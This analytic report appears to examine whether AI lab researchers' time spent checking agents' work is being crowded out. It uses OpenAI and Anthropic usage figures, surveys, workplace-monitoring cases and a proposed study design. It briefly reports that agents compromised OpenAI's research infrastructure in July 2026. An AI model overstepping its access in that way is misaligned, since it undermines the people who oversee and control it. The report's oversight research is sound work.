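Running time is easier to compare with human work. According to OpenAI's September report, agents ran for less total time than humans worked until June, but by mid-August they ran for 3.1 workdays per human workday. By October, agent running time had reached 5.7 workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours, according to The Rundown AI's account of OpenAI's second report, published on 18 November. In June, the heaviest 1% of the company's daily users regularly ran agents for more than 60 hours a day.

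The table shows how much checking each agent-hour could get at these ratios. The second column is calculated as if researchers always spent 20% of their working time checking, which is a made-up figure. The third is calculated as if they spent all of it checking.

| 2026 | Agent-hours per human hour | Checking per agent-hour at 20% of the day | Most checking possible per agent-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
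| June | about 1 | 12 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | 3.9 minutes | 19.4 minutes |
| October | 5.7 | 2.1 minutes | 10.5 minutes |

If OpenAI's researchers spent 20% of their time checking in June, each agent-hour got 12 minutes of checking. By October they couldn't have matched that even by checking all day. The same holds for any June share above about 18%. If the June share was 5%, they would have had to raise it to 29% to keep up, which is possible but would have been a drastic change in four months. So checking per agent-hour has very probably fallen. This is the firmest conclusion about checking that the published figures allow, and it follows from the growth in machine time alone.

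The ratios are approximate. OpenAI counts everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including some people who manage projects or build infrastructure, and its September figures leave out some agent use. The August figure is per human workday and the October figure is per researcher per day, which may not be quite the same.

Averages also hide big differences between people. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI used more than $600 of computing per day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while the top tenth used more than $7,000. Suppose nine researchers each run one agent workday per day and a tenth researcher runs 22. The average is 3.1, but the nine could in principle watch everything their agents do, while the tenth researcher has at most 2.7 minutes for each hour of agent work.

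The Rundown AI reports that median spending had risen to $2,400 a day by October. That is about four times the August figure, although total running time had less than doubled. Perhaps the typical researcher was catching up with the heavy users, or people had moved to models that cost more per hour. Spending is therefore a poor measure of running time, and a worse measure of how much work needs checking.

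In October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Outside the company, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that only a little over 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, managed three or more at once at some point each week. Studies of ordinary developers may therefore understate how much of an AI researcher's day involves parallel work. But the September counts at OpenAI include agents that other agents started. If a researcher gave one agent a job and it split the work among three others, she would count as running four agents even though she had directed only one.

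### What the agents are working on

OpenAI also sorted its agents' tokens into the six phases of Epoch AI's taxonomy. In January, most of the tokens went to writing research and infrastructure code. By August, token use had grown for every kind of work, notably in technical help and in monitoring training and evaluation runs. High-level planning still accounted for a tiny fraction of the tokens.

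These figures may not show how researchers spend their day, because token counts can be almost unrelated to human working time. Suppose a researcher types two sentences, and an agent writes 3,000 lines of code that she accepts after a glance. She then argues with colleagues for three hours about which experiment to run next. Nearly all the tokens would count toward the building phase, even though she spent nearly all her time choosing questions.

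The growth in monitoring is the most interesting result for oversight, and it has two possible explanations. Agents may have taken over the watching that people used to do, which would free several hours a week. Or the company may be running more experiments and having agents watch the additional ones, while people watch as many as before. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter did reach its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company notes that its computing power also grew a great deal. Sorting tokens by phase can't distinguish between these explanations or show whether anyone read what the agents wrote about the runs.

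OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a larger share of researchers' effort. If checking is one of those tasks, its share should rise, but it may not be one if agents are good at finding one another's mistakes. The token figures don't show how much time researchers spend checking, because a person generates no tokens while reading.

### Fewer questions for colleagues

One of the OpenAI figures does measure human behaviour, namely how many requests for technical support researchers post in one of the main internal channels. That number has fallen, and the company knows of no other human-run channel where requests have risen to match. Attendance at several teams' office hours fell too, so it is reasonable to believe that people are asking agents instead.

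Fewer requests probably save time for both the person asking and the person answering. If a request used to take each of them 20 minutes, then 30 fewer requests a week save 20 hours of human work. But the number of posts doesn't measure how long the conversations lasted, and a researcher who asks an agent still spends some time describing the problem and trying the answer.

When researchers take questions to an AI instead of a colleague, some oversight may be lost. A colleague who comes over to fix a crashed run may also notice that the evaluation data has leaked into the training set. At Bell Laboratories, the diaries missed short, unplanned contacts, including requests for informal code review. An Anthropic employee said small favours like these create "a little mutual awareness", and considered each one that now goes to Claude a lost chance to work together. Nobody knows how often such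 conversations caught serious faults, so it's hard to say how much their loss matters.

Fortune (2026) exaggerated this result by reporting that several OpenAI teams had stopped holding office hours. OpenAI itself reported that only one team had.

### How often people step in

Intervention rates are an imperfect measure of supervision because they also depend on which tasks researchers delegate. The Rundown AI reports that, for delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, OpenAI estimates its agents completed 46% without human intervention in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks also changed, so researchers may have got better at choosing what to delegate, in addition to having better agents.

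OpenAI reported in September that more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one intervention. That is a share of successful tasks, not of all the tasks researchers delegated. Suppose researchers delegate 100 such tasks and 60 succeed, 33 of them after an intervention. Then 55% of the successful tasks needed intervention, and 27% of all the tasks succeeded without it. Fortune wrongly described these as tasks that took the agents four to eight hours. The hours are an estimate of how long a person would need, and the agent might have finished in 40 minutes.

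A higher rate of unaided success should reduce the human effort each task needs, but total effort may not have fallen. In March, 77 of every 100 two-to-four-hour tasks either failed or needed a person, compared with 54 in October. If researchers delegated 43% more of these tasks in October, the number that failed or needed a person would be the same as in March. Running time rose by about 84% between mid-August and October alone. Some of that rise may reflect longer tasks rather than more of them, but total effort seems more likely to have risen than fallen.

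Interventions also vary in length. One researcher types "use the other dataset" and returns to her paper, while another spends an hour finding out why the results are implausibly good. Each counts as one intervention, but the first researcher was directing the agent and the second was checking its work, and perhaps correcting it as well.

People intervene only when they notice a problem, so they will intervene less if they stop looking. Suppose an agent performs 100 tasks in March and 100 in September, and makes a serious mistake in 40 of them each month. In March the researchers notice 30 of the mistakes and correct them. In September they are busier and notice only 15. The share of tasks completed without correction rises from 70% to 85%, although the agent has not improved.

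OpenAI partly guarded against this in September by counting only tasks for which it could find out the true outcome. That excludes many uncertain cases, but the results may not apply to work whose quality is hard to establish, where checking matters most. The company used an agent to classify the outcomes and left out any point on its charts with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Anthropic's corresponding figure depends more on how closely staff check the agent's work. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success if the coding agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Anthropic also reports that for a year its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude mid-task less and less often. Much of this must be real improvement,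 because models got far better at independent tests over the same period. But the success rate would also rise if staff had become less attentive, and the published figures don't show how large that effect is.

Planting faults in the agents' work would show why people intervene less often. If they intervene half as often but still catch the same share of the planted faults, they are intervening less because they have less reason to.

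### What the staff say

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller, partly because developers have overestimated such gains before.

The question was about output, so the answer doesn't directly measure hours. If total checking time stayed the same, a fourfold rise in output would leave a quarter as much time to check each piece of work, and the eightfold rise in merged code would leave an eighth as much for each line.

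Important judgements have relied heavily on small staff surveys. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the company's judgement of how capable its models were at research rested mainly on an internal survey of 16 people, because the models had already reached the top of most of the relevant tests. If four of 16 randomly chosen people answered yes to a question, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all staff who would answer yes would run from about 7% to 52%. A survey of that size could help researchers learn how people work with agents, but it couldn't detect a change of five percentage points in how they spend their time.

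OpenAI surveyed 101 people for its November report. According to The Rundown AI, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount in exchange for three months of access to frontier agents. This measures how much people value agents, and presumably few respondents were thinking about oversight. If a team of ten made this trade and kept running 57 agent workdays a day, the load would rise from 5.7 agent workdays per person to 9.5, leaving at most 6.3 minutes of human time to oversee each agent-hour.

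In interviews for the same report, people also complained about agents' research judgement and about "AI slop". These complaints are slight evidence that people check agents' work, since they must have looked at the slop to complain about it. More worryingly, one Anthropic employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore." Another had not written any code for about five months. These are individual comments that the company chose to publish, and they prove nothing about the average researcher. But they describe how people would lose their capacity for oversight if Chan and colleagues are right that it depends on staying close to the code.

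Unusually, METR (2026) asked people directly how they divide their working time. However, its respondents came from many kinds of technical work, and their answers are hard to use here because some totals exceeded 100%.

### Work that Claude leads

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives newer figures on how much of the research AI performs, how well people can oversee agents' actions, and how the company allocates computing power. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading a task means completing most of it from a broad request while a person supervises, which is close to a 4 on Epoch AI's scale. Some of the ratings come from Claude.

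This figure weights tasks by human working time. Calculating it would require the missing data on how people now divide their time only if the weights are current hours, rather than the hours people spent before AI took over tasks. Suppose a researcher used to spend 20 hours a week on coding and 20 on choosing experiments. Claude then takes the lead on coding, and she needs only five hours a week to supervise it. Claude leads 50% of the work if tasks are weighted by the original hours, but 20% (5 of 25 hours) if they are weighted by current hours. The original hours are better for measuring automation, because current hours give a task less weight as soon as AI saves time on it.

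Neither version would show how much of the five hours went to checking. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude diagnosed a broken pipeline, repaired it, tested the repair and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The work counts as AI-led whether the engineer approved in five seconds or read the whole fix first.

The oversight part of the same publication covers the company's ability to monitor what agents do on its systems and to intervene. In Chan and colleagues' terms, this is closer to oversight capacity than to the oversight people achieve. A company needs to be able to stop an agent, but that ability doesn't mean someone is watching when the agent goes wrong.

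On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service its training depended on. It then restored the service with much tighter restrictions and expanded automated monitoring. These measures could increase the time people spend on oversight, because somebody has to investigate the alerts, or reduce it by making constant watching unnecessary. Teams also had to rearrange their work to fit the new restrictions. Some of the difference between how researchers spent their time in June and August 2026 will therefore probably come from this episode rather than from gradual changes in what agents can do.

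### Do people follow up on AI's answers?

There is better evidence on what academic scientists do after AI gives them an answer, though only some of the computer scientists among them are AI researchers in the sense used here. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academics. On average, the scientists followed up on AI's output after about a third of requests. A follow-up could ask for clarification, a check or a revision.

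Scientists can check AI's work without sending a follow-up message, so a follow-up rate of one third does not mean that they leave the other two thirds unchecked. A chemist who asks for the boiling point of a solvent might look it up in a handbook, and a physicist might work through a derivation on paper and find no mistakes. Some follow-ups also involve no checking, such as a request for a shorter version of a paragraph. The true rate of checking could be well above or well below one third.

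The pattern within tasks is more informative. For the same kind of scientific task, Liao and colleagues found that people followed up more often when the request needed greater scientific expertise. This suggests that scientists sensibly give more attention to answers that are harder to get right, but they may just need more clarification of difficult answers. The study also looked at chat messages, more than half of which concerned reading and writing, so it doesn't test what researchers do when they are running several agents under a deadline.

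The figures for AI-written code are less reassuring. No review was recorded for 61% of agent-written changes, though the developer who directed the agent may have read the code line by line before submitting it. Neither the study behind that figure nor the survey of 203 developers measured how the time people spend on review has changed.

In METR's early-2025 screen recordings, open-source developers spent roughly 9% of the time reviewing and cleaning up AI output. Because this figure is rough and comes from open-source developers, it can't serve as the starting point for a trend at OpenAI or Anthropic.

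### Is checking being crowded out?

OpenAI's November report has a section called "Where researchers allocate their time", which it lists among the inputs to research. The Rundown AI's account of the report gives no figures from that section. Data on how researchers divide their time would be an improvement on token counts. To be evidence about crowding out, though, the data would have to separate time spent checking agents' work from time spent directing agents, cover at least two dates, and be compared with what the agents produced.

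None of the other company figures described here gives human time by activity, and none separates checking from directing or relates it to output.

There is strong evidence that agents are producing more work for people to check. Agents run several times as long as they did in the spring, and engineers at Anthropic merge far more code. In April, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for one class of error at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. Spending 15 minutes reading each fix would take 200 hours, or five weeks of full-time work.

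METR estimated in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't easily examine that judgement.

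Each task may also need less checking now that agents finish a larger share of tasks unaided, but the figures for unaided success don't measure the faults that remain in their work.

The most direct evidence of pressure is Anthropic's report that human code review has become a bottleneck. This could be a sign that review has not been crowded out, since a queue forms when people insist on reviewing changes before they are merged. If Anthropic's engineers had started approving changes without reading them, the queue would have disappeared. The bottleneck therefore suggests that at least some review was still delaying changes in the middle of 2026, and that the company had a growing reason to speed it up.

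Based on the published figures, checking per agent-hour has very likely fallen, at least at OpenAI. The figures give good reason to worry about crowding out, but they don't show that it has happened, because agents may also have become reliable enough to need less attention.

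## How does being measured change what people do?

Measuring how much researchers check agents' work can change the result. Suppose a company announces that it will record how long people spend reading agents' code. Priya reads more carefully for a few weeks because she knows someone may look. Tom leaves the code review window open while he eats lunch, which the software may record as reading time. Lena, who hardly checks anything, refuses to install the software, so the data doesn't include her.

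All three raise the company's average. A study needs a different defence against each, because Priya's record is accurate but doesn't describe an ordinary week, Tom's is false, and Lena has no record.

### People who know they are being recorded

Meyer, Murphy and colleagues (2017), in *Design Recommendations for Self-Monitoring in the Workplace*, gave 43 developers at a large software company a tool that logged the programs, documents and websites they used for three weeks. It also prompted them about once an hour to report how productive they felt, and showed them a summary of each day. In the final survey, 81.5% said that running the tool had made them more aware of their work and productivity. While 40.7% said they had tried to change some of their habits, such as by avoiding distractions or spending their time on email better, about as many said they had changed nothing.

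Judging by the percentages, only 27 people answered those questions, so the 40.7% is 11 people, with a 95% confidence interval from about 24% to 59%. Meyer and colleagues also relied on self-reported habits and did not test whether respondents' hours had shifted.

These developers had volunteered and their managers couldn't see the data, so they were probably reacting more to what they learned about themselves than to being watched. People might react less to software that records them without showing them anything, and more to software their employer controls. Meyer and colleagues cite an experiment by Kim and colleagues in which feedback made people more productive only when it was framed negatively. A message such as "you left 14 of your agents' changes unread this week" might therefore be a good way to increase checking, but it would ruin a measurement of how much people normally check,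 so a study should not show participants its results until it ends.

A company can estimate how much people react to being measured if its tools kept logs before it announced the study. If people averaged 5 hours a week in the review tool in February, 6 hours a week in the two weeks after the announcement and 5.2 hours a week a month later, most of the jump was probably a reaction, and the company can discard the first month of data. This works only for activities the earlier logs covered.

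### Improving the number instead of the work

In the spring of 2026, technology executives treated heavy AI use as a sign of a strong employee, according to *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as 'tokenmaxxing' fades as a corporate fad* (O'Brien, 2026). Nvidia's chief executive said something was wrong if an engineer earning $500,000 wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens.

Some employees responded by using more tokens. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Amazon staff ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company closed in May. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard that covered more than 85,000 colleagues and gave the leaders titles such as "Token Legend". Its top user used about 281 billion tokens in 30 days, according to figures relayed by the Chinese technology site Huxiu in *当Token成为绩效，员工被赶进新赛马场* (2026). That is roughly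 7 billion words a day, of which people could have read only a tiny fraction.

In October, an Amazon vice president wrote in a memo to engineers that token counts and lines of code were "deeply flawed" measures of productivity, but that measures of AI use still correlate well with the outputs that matter. He encouraged managers to look into the lightest and heaviest users on their teams. He may be right about the correlation, but it could weaken once people know their manager is looking at how much they use AI.

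Padding of this kind would also distort the ratio of checking to agent-hours. If a researcher doubles her agent-hours by running pointless tasks to look busy, the ratio halves, even though she checks her real work as much as before. A company that reports such figures should say whether it ranks or rewards staff by them, though Amazon's experience doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI padded the running times it publishes.

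Rewarding AI use can also cause real crowding out. Shopify's chief executive complained in September about "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that leave colleagues with more to review.

A target for checking time would be just as easy to game. Suppose a company asks for five hours of review a week and counts the time the review window is in front. Tom could meet the target by leaving it in front for an hour at lunch every workday. The company could stop the clock after two minutes without a click or keystroke, the point at which Meyer and colleagues' program recorded a person as idle. Tom's lunches would then add only ten minutes a week, unless he clicked now and then. But a short limit also misses silent reading, so tightening the rule would mostly penalize people who read slowly and think.

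People can also meet the target without cheating. A researcher who is an hour short of her five hours on Friday afternoon can review some routine changes a second time and leave the long, high-stakes one for next week. She did work the five hours, but not on what the company wanted.

Two signs would suggest gaming. If many people's weekly totals are just above five hours, some are probably working to the target. And if checking takes up 12% of the week in the logs but people report it at only 5% of random prompts, they are probably leaving windows open without reading them. People could also lie when prompted, though one developer in the 2017 study claimed to be "much more honest" when reporting productivity than if software had decided it. It would be simpler not to set a target for any figure the study depends on.

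### People who refuse

Even when a study has strong privacy protection, many people don't take part, and some who do don't share their data. Meyer and colleagues invited 1,600 developers to a survey. Of the 413 who replied, 160 said they were interested in trying the software, and 33 of those signed up, as did ten people recommended by other participants. The software stored all its data on the developer's own computer. At the end, the researchers asked participants to share their records and let them obscure anything sensitive first. Ten of the 43 shared nothing, and three obscured parts of what they sent.

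Developers in the earlier stages of the project said they feared that if managers or teammates saw the data, it could have severe consequences for their employment or put them under more pressure.

People also avoid measurement that takes effort. In the first two trials, a set of questions popped up every 90 minutes and took several minutes to answer. Of the participants, 45% found it too intrusive, and many postponed it or turned it off. The researchers then switched to one question an hour, answered with a single click, and only 3 of the 33 people who shared their data disabled it.

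Dropouts distort a study of change most when people leave because of the change. Suppose 77 researchers share their data in March and spend 20% of their time checking. By September, 20 of them have cut that to 5% and the rest haven't changed, so the true average is about 16%. If those 20 withdraw because they don't want anyone to see their figures, the study will still report 20%. METR's second experiment had a related problem when developers declined to do half their work without AI.

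The study can at least check whether this is happening. If the company already has pooled logs from its review tool, it can compare the totals for people who left and those who stayed, without identifying anyone.

### What happened when Meta recorded its staff

A recording of a researcher's screen can include her bank balance, a message from a colleague who never agreed to take part, and the design of an unreleased model. Meta tried this kind of recording in 2026, though to collect data for training AI models rather than to measure working time.

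In April, Meta told its US employees that a tool called the Model Capability Initiative would record their mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related programs and websites, and take occasional snapshots of their screens, according to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026). Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, described a future in which agents do most of the work while people "direct, review and help them improve". He wanted agents to learn from the moments when people felt the need to step in, so the recordings would have included much of what a study of supervision needs.

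Meta employees asked how the tool, which could observe their activity in Gmail, would avoid collecting their health and financial information. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Bosworth replied that they might do best not to check personal email on a work computer, and that nobody could opt out on a company laptop. Employees also worried that the tool would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that Meta would use the data to build their replacements.

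*Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that by early June, Meta had begun letting staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or apply for an exemption. Opponents still wanted the program scrapped "entirely, immediately, forever", and more than 1,800 people, about 2% of the workforce, eventually signed their petition. But Meta was laying off a tenth of its staff at the time, so many who objected may not have wanted to sign.

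Then a Meta engineer discovered that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta paused the program on 22 June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*). It was still suspended two months later, and the company indicated that taking part would be optional if the program returned (Business Standard, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*).

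Letting researchers pause the recording helps protect their privacy but damages the data. Two half-hour pauses leave 12.5% of an eight-hour day blank, and that blank time may well include work, such as when a researcher pauses to do her banking and then checks on an agent before she resumes recording.

Meta had promised from the start not to use the recordings in performance reviews, but its staff had reasons to doubt such promises. Huxiu reports that 26 employees sued the company over the layoffs, alleging that it had counted their token use and AI activity, even while they were on sick or parental leave. The allegation concerns different data from the recordings, but a researcher deciding whether to install tracking software is unlikely to distinguish between the two.

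### Google's seven rules

Google has logged its developers' work for years under much stricter limits. Jaspan and colleagues list seven rules for InSession, the system that turns Google's tool logs into hours:

1. Collect logs only from employees, and only from the tools Google gives them for their work.
2. Concentrate on tools that people use purely for work. For tools with mixed uses, such as email, avoid collecting details that identify the task.
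3. Don't collect what employees write, apart from things the whole company can already see, such as the locations of code files.
4. Encrypt the stored data.
5. Keep a record of who accesses it.
6. Don't report on individuals without their prior consent, and make sure nobody can pick them out of pooled figures.
7. Delete individual data after a set period, which is three years at Google. Pooled data can stay indefinitely.

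Under the sixth rule, Google also keeps the data out of performance evaluations, partly on principle and partly because research suggests that developers oppose being evaluated with such data.

Meta's tool conflicted with at least the second and third rules, because it took screenshots and ran in Gmail. The third rule would also restrict a study of agents. A researcher writes her instructions to an agent, so a company following the rule could count them but not read them. It couldn't tell "check this again, the totals look wrong" from "now do the next file". The deletion rule is less of a problem, since three years is long enough to compare one year with the next.

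### What the law allows

A US company that wanted to record its researchers would face few legal restrictions. Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Yale, told Reuters that there is no federal limit on surveillance of workers, and that state laws at most require employers to tell workers about it in broad terms.

European law is much stricter than the law in American states, none of which requires much more than notice. Valerio De Stefano, a law professor at York University in Toronto, thought monitoring like Meta's would probably violate the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Italy explicitly bans electronic monitoring to track employees' productivity. German courts allow keystroke logging only in exceptional circumstances, such as suspicion of a serious crime. In 2017, Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled that an employer could not use keystroke records and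 screenshots to justify dismissing a web developer. The employer had told staff that it would log their computer use, but giving notice was not enough because the employer had no concrete suspicion of serious misconduct when it installed the software.

De Stefano was commenting on Meta's tool, which collects far more than a study using voluntary prompts and pooled logs would. A company that wants to compare its researchers in San Francisco and Paris might therefore have to use prompts and pooled logs in both offices. If it records screens in one office and sends prompts in the other, it won't know whether a difference comes from the researchers or the method.

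### What the company has to lose

Time data can reveal a company's plans. Chan and colleagues rate the sensitivity of their time metric as low to moderate, but expect it to be higher for detailed breakdowns, which could expose strategic priorities or weaknesses. If a company reported that a fifth of its researchers' time had moved to building training data for robots, its competitors would learn something valuable. They would learn much less from the total time spent on checking across the whole company.

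A company that measures itself may also prefer a flattering result. For some of their other metrics, Chan and colleagues expect companies to share strong results and leave out weak ones. A company could do the same with time data without falsifying anything, because it has to make many judgment calls, such as how long a person can be inactive before the clock stops. Suppose it calculates the change in time spent checking in six defensible ways, with independent errors and a standard error of 2 points each, and publishes the highest figure. That figure will be about 2.5 points too high on average. Calculations from the same records share much of their error, so the actual bias would be smaller, but still upward.

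### Remedies and what they cost

Pooling people's figures protects individuals and hides most of a company's plans, but a small group's average can still reveal one person's figure. If ten researchers spend an average of 20% of their time checking, and the average is 18% after one of them leaves, anyone can work out that she spent 38%. So the company needs a minimum group size, and it shouldn't publish figures for groups that differ by only one or two people. With these limits, the company can't see the variation within a small team, which would show whether the two people who run most of the agents have stopped checking.

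Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect some sensitive metrics confidentially, perhaps as totals for the whole industry. They don't list researchers' time among those metrics. Industry totals would also hide changes at individual companies. If the share of time spent checking rises from 20% to 25% at two of three equal-sized companies and falls from 20% to 10% at the third, the average is still 20%.

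Processing recordings on the researcher's own computer would protect the contents of her screen. The software would label each stretch of time, send only a label such as "checking, 25 minutes", and delete the pictures, so a leak could not expose her messages the way Meta's did. But nobody could check the labels later, or relabel old recordings when a new model replaces the one that labeled them. The company could keep a few days of recordings from volunteers for these purposes, although volunteers may not be typical.

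People would have much less reason to fake activity, such as by leaving a window open, if a separate research team held the individual records and managers saw only pooled results. The drawback is that the company couldn't act on what the research team learns about one person. If someone approved the work of thirty agents without opening any of it, her manager wouldn't find out from the study. The company would have to look for such dangerous gaps in oversight another way, such as by auditing work at random.

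The best protection against a flattering answer is an outside custodian that can publish the results whatever they are. Chan and colleagues suggest restricting some sensitive metrics to outside auditors or key government officials. But a company will want to remove project names before handing over its data, and without them the custodian can't tell a change to a safety test from a change to a chart's colours. The company would have to label each piece of work as high-stakes or routine first, and the custodian would need to inspect a sample of the originals on the company's premises to check that the company had labelled them honestly.

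## What study would give an answer that outsiders could trust?

A study can combine methods so that each makes up for some of the others' errors. The table compares the options. Its entries for cost and privacy are rough judgements.

| Method | Main bias | Resolution | Burden on researchers | Cost | Privacy risk | Fitness for tracking change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective estimates | Large errors in either direction | Weeks or months | Minutes per survey | Very low | Low | Poor, except for very large shifts |
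| Time diaries | Short checks vanish into longer entries, and busy days go missing | 15 minutes to an hour | 3–15 minutes a day | Low | Moderate | Fair, if the form asks about short checks |
| Experience sampling | People miss prompts, and prompts may remind them to check | A single moment, but precise only for groups | About 90 seconds per prompt | Moderate | Low to moderate | Good, with the same people each time |
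| Tool logs | Silent reading goes unrecorded, and open windows count as work | Seconds, but only at the computer | Almost none | High at first, then low | Moderate to high | Good only while the tools stay the same |
| Labelled screen recordings | Thinking and waiting look alike, and volunteers may not be typical | About ten seconds | Low, unless people label their own | High | Very high | Poor alone, but useful for correcting other methods |

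Experience sampling is the best single method for finding out whether people spend less of their time checking agents' work. It can't show which changes nobody opened or how long each check lasted, so a study also needs logs.

### A combined study for one company

Suppose a company with 400 researchers wants a new figure every quarter. It could collect four kinds of data:

- Tool logs cover all 400 people. They show how long agents ran, which changes nobody opened and which window was in front, and a program uses them to label each minute with an activity.
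- Random prompts go to a panel of 60 researchers, who each answer about 30 a quarter and stay on the panel from one quarter to the next. That is enough people to detect a five-point fall in checking, even if a few drop out.
- The same 60 people keep a diary on three random days each quarter. The diaries cover work away from the computer and show what people did before and after each check.
- Twenty volunteers record their screens for two days each quarter. The recordings are the validation sample, a small set of more accurate observations that the company uses to find and correct errors in the logs.

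At the end of each recorded day, software picks 50 random moments. The volunteer watches a short clip of each one and says what she was doing, much as the programmers in the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues did. Her answer can show whether she was checking or waiting, which the recording alone can't. Someone from outside the company labels the same clips without seeing her answers, and the two then discuss any disagreements.

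If a prompt takes 90 seconds, a diary day 15 minutes and a clip one minute, each round would take about 45 hours for prompts, 45 for diaries and 33 for clips. Four rounds a year would take roughly 500 hours, less than 0.1% of the time that 400 full-time researchers work in a year. Building the log system and persuading people to take part would take more effort.

The company should publish both estimates of the share of time spent checking, one from the prompts and one from the corrected logs. If they differ by more than their margins of error, at least one is wrong, and readers should know that before they rely on either.

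### Correcting mislabelled time

The correction depends on two error rates. Sensitivity is the share of real checking time that the logs label as checking. Specificity is the share of all other time that they correctly label as something else. The share of checking in the logs is therefore

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

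true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the logs show 20% of working time as checking, and the recordings show that the logs have a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.95, then the true share is (0.20 − 0.05)/(0.70 − 0.05), or about 23%.

Six months later, researchers have switched to a new agent and read its code in a terminal the logs don't cover well. The logs still show 20%, but sensitivity has fallen to 0.5, so the true share is 0.15/0.45, or 33%. A company that kept using the old sensitivity would report 23% both times and miss a ten-point rise. If sensitivity had instead risen from 0.5 to 0.7 while the logs stayed at 20%, the same mistake would have hidden a ten-point fall.

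The company has to repeat the validation whenever its tools change, including when it adopts a new agent, updates the labelling program or changes what the logs collect. Quarterly validation would also catch changes in people's habits, such as a switch from scrolling through code to reading agents' summaries.

Small errors in specificity matter a great deal because most of the day is not spent checking. If specificity in the first example were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the true share would be 21% instead of 23%. With 2,000 independent clips, uncertainty about the two error rates would add a margin of about plus or minus two points to the 23%. The real margin would be wider because clips from one person resemble each other, so recruiting more volunteers would help more than taking more clips from each.

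The volunteers may also work differently from everyone else. The company can test this by comparing each of the panel's answers with the log label for the same minute. If the logs correctly label 70% of the volunteers' checking but only 55% of the panel's, the company shouldn't apply the volunteers' error rates to all 400 people. The error rates also don't fit the data if they produce an estimated share below zero, as they would with an observed share of 4% and a specificity of 0.95.

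Specificity can change even if the software doesn't. If time spent directing agents often appears in the logs as checking, but time in meetings rarely does, specificity will fall as people direct agents more. The company should therefore record how often each activity is logged as each of the others, instead of relying on one overall rate.

### Starting when hand work is already rare

Many AI researchers have already handed most of their coding to agents, so it's too late to measure how they worked before. The company could apply its current categories to old calendars and review-tool logs, but it has no recordings from that time to show how often the labels would be wrong. It could ask people what they remember, but their answers would reveal only very large changes. Asking them to work without agents for a week wouldn't recreate the past either, because many would refuse and the rest would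 be out of practice.

To study crowding out, the company needs to measure how much checking people do now, before the next agent is released and they start running more agents. A baseline from before people used agents isn't necessary. The company should try to finish a round of measurement shortly before each major release, so that every release has its own baseline.

Chan and colleagues warn that many of their metrics are lagging indicators, which measure automation that has already happened. By the time the figures look worrying, there may be much less time to respond. Recording an imperfect baseline this quarter is therefore more useful than waiting until next year for a better one.

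### Changing the categories without breaking the trend

New kinds of work will appear that the original categories don't cover. Chan and colleagues point out a related problem with productivity surveys, which can miss gains on tasks that researchers no longer consider part of their job and can also miss new tasks, such as reading agents' logs.

Each set of categories should have a version number and written rules. When the company changes them, it should code one quarter's data under both versions. Suppose version 1 counts reading an automated reviewer's report as checking, while version 2 puts it in a separate category. In the quarter coded both ways, checking takes 20% of time under version 1 and 16% under version 2. The next quarter, it takes 14% under version 2. Checking fell by two points, but comparing 20% with 14% would show a fall of six.

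### Agents, hiring or new priorities?

The average share of time spent checking can fall even if nobody changes how they work. Suppose 80 experienced researchers spend 25% of their time checking and 20 new ones spend 10%, for an average of 22%. If the company hires 60 more researchers who also spend 10%, the average drops to 17.5%. A panel that follows the same people would show no change. The company should report the panel's result separately from the average for all staff and say how many people joined and left each team.

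New priorities have a similar effect. If people on safety projects spend 30% of their time checking and people on product launches spend 10%, moving from an even split of staff to one quarter on safety lowers the average from 20% to 15%. Recalculating the September figure with March's mix of projects would show that habits within projects hadn't changed. But the move could still do harm, because less work now gets the closer checking, so the company should publish both the original and recalculated figures.

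The company also needs a dated list of events that could affect how people spend their time. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI restricted its Astra model to more secure research environments. The following week, the computing power going to experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, and an increase for experiments on other models offset about 85% of the decline. Researchers may well have shifted their time in the same way, for reasons unrelated to how capable agents had become.

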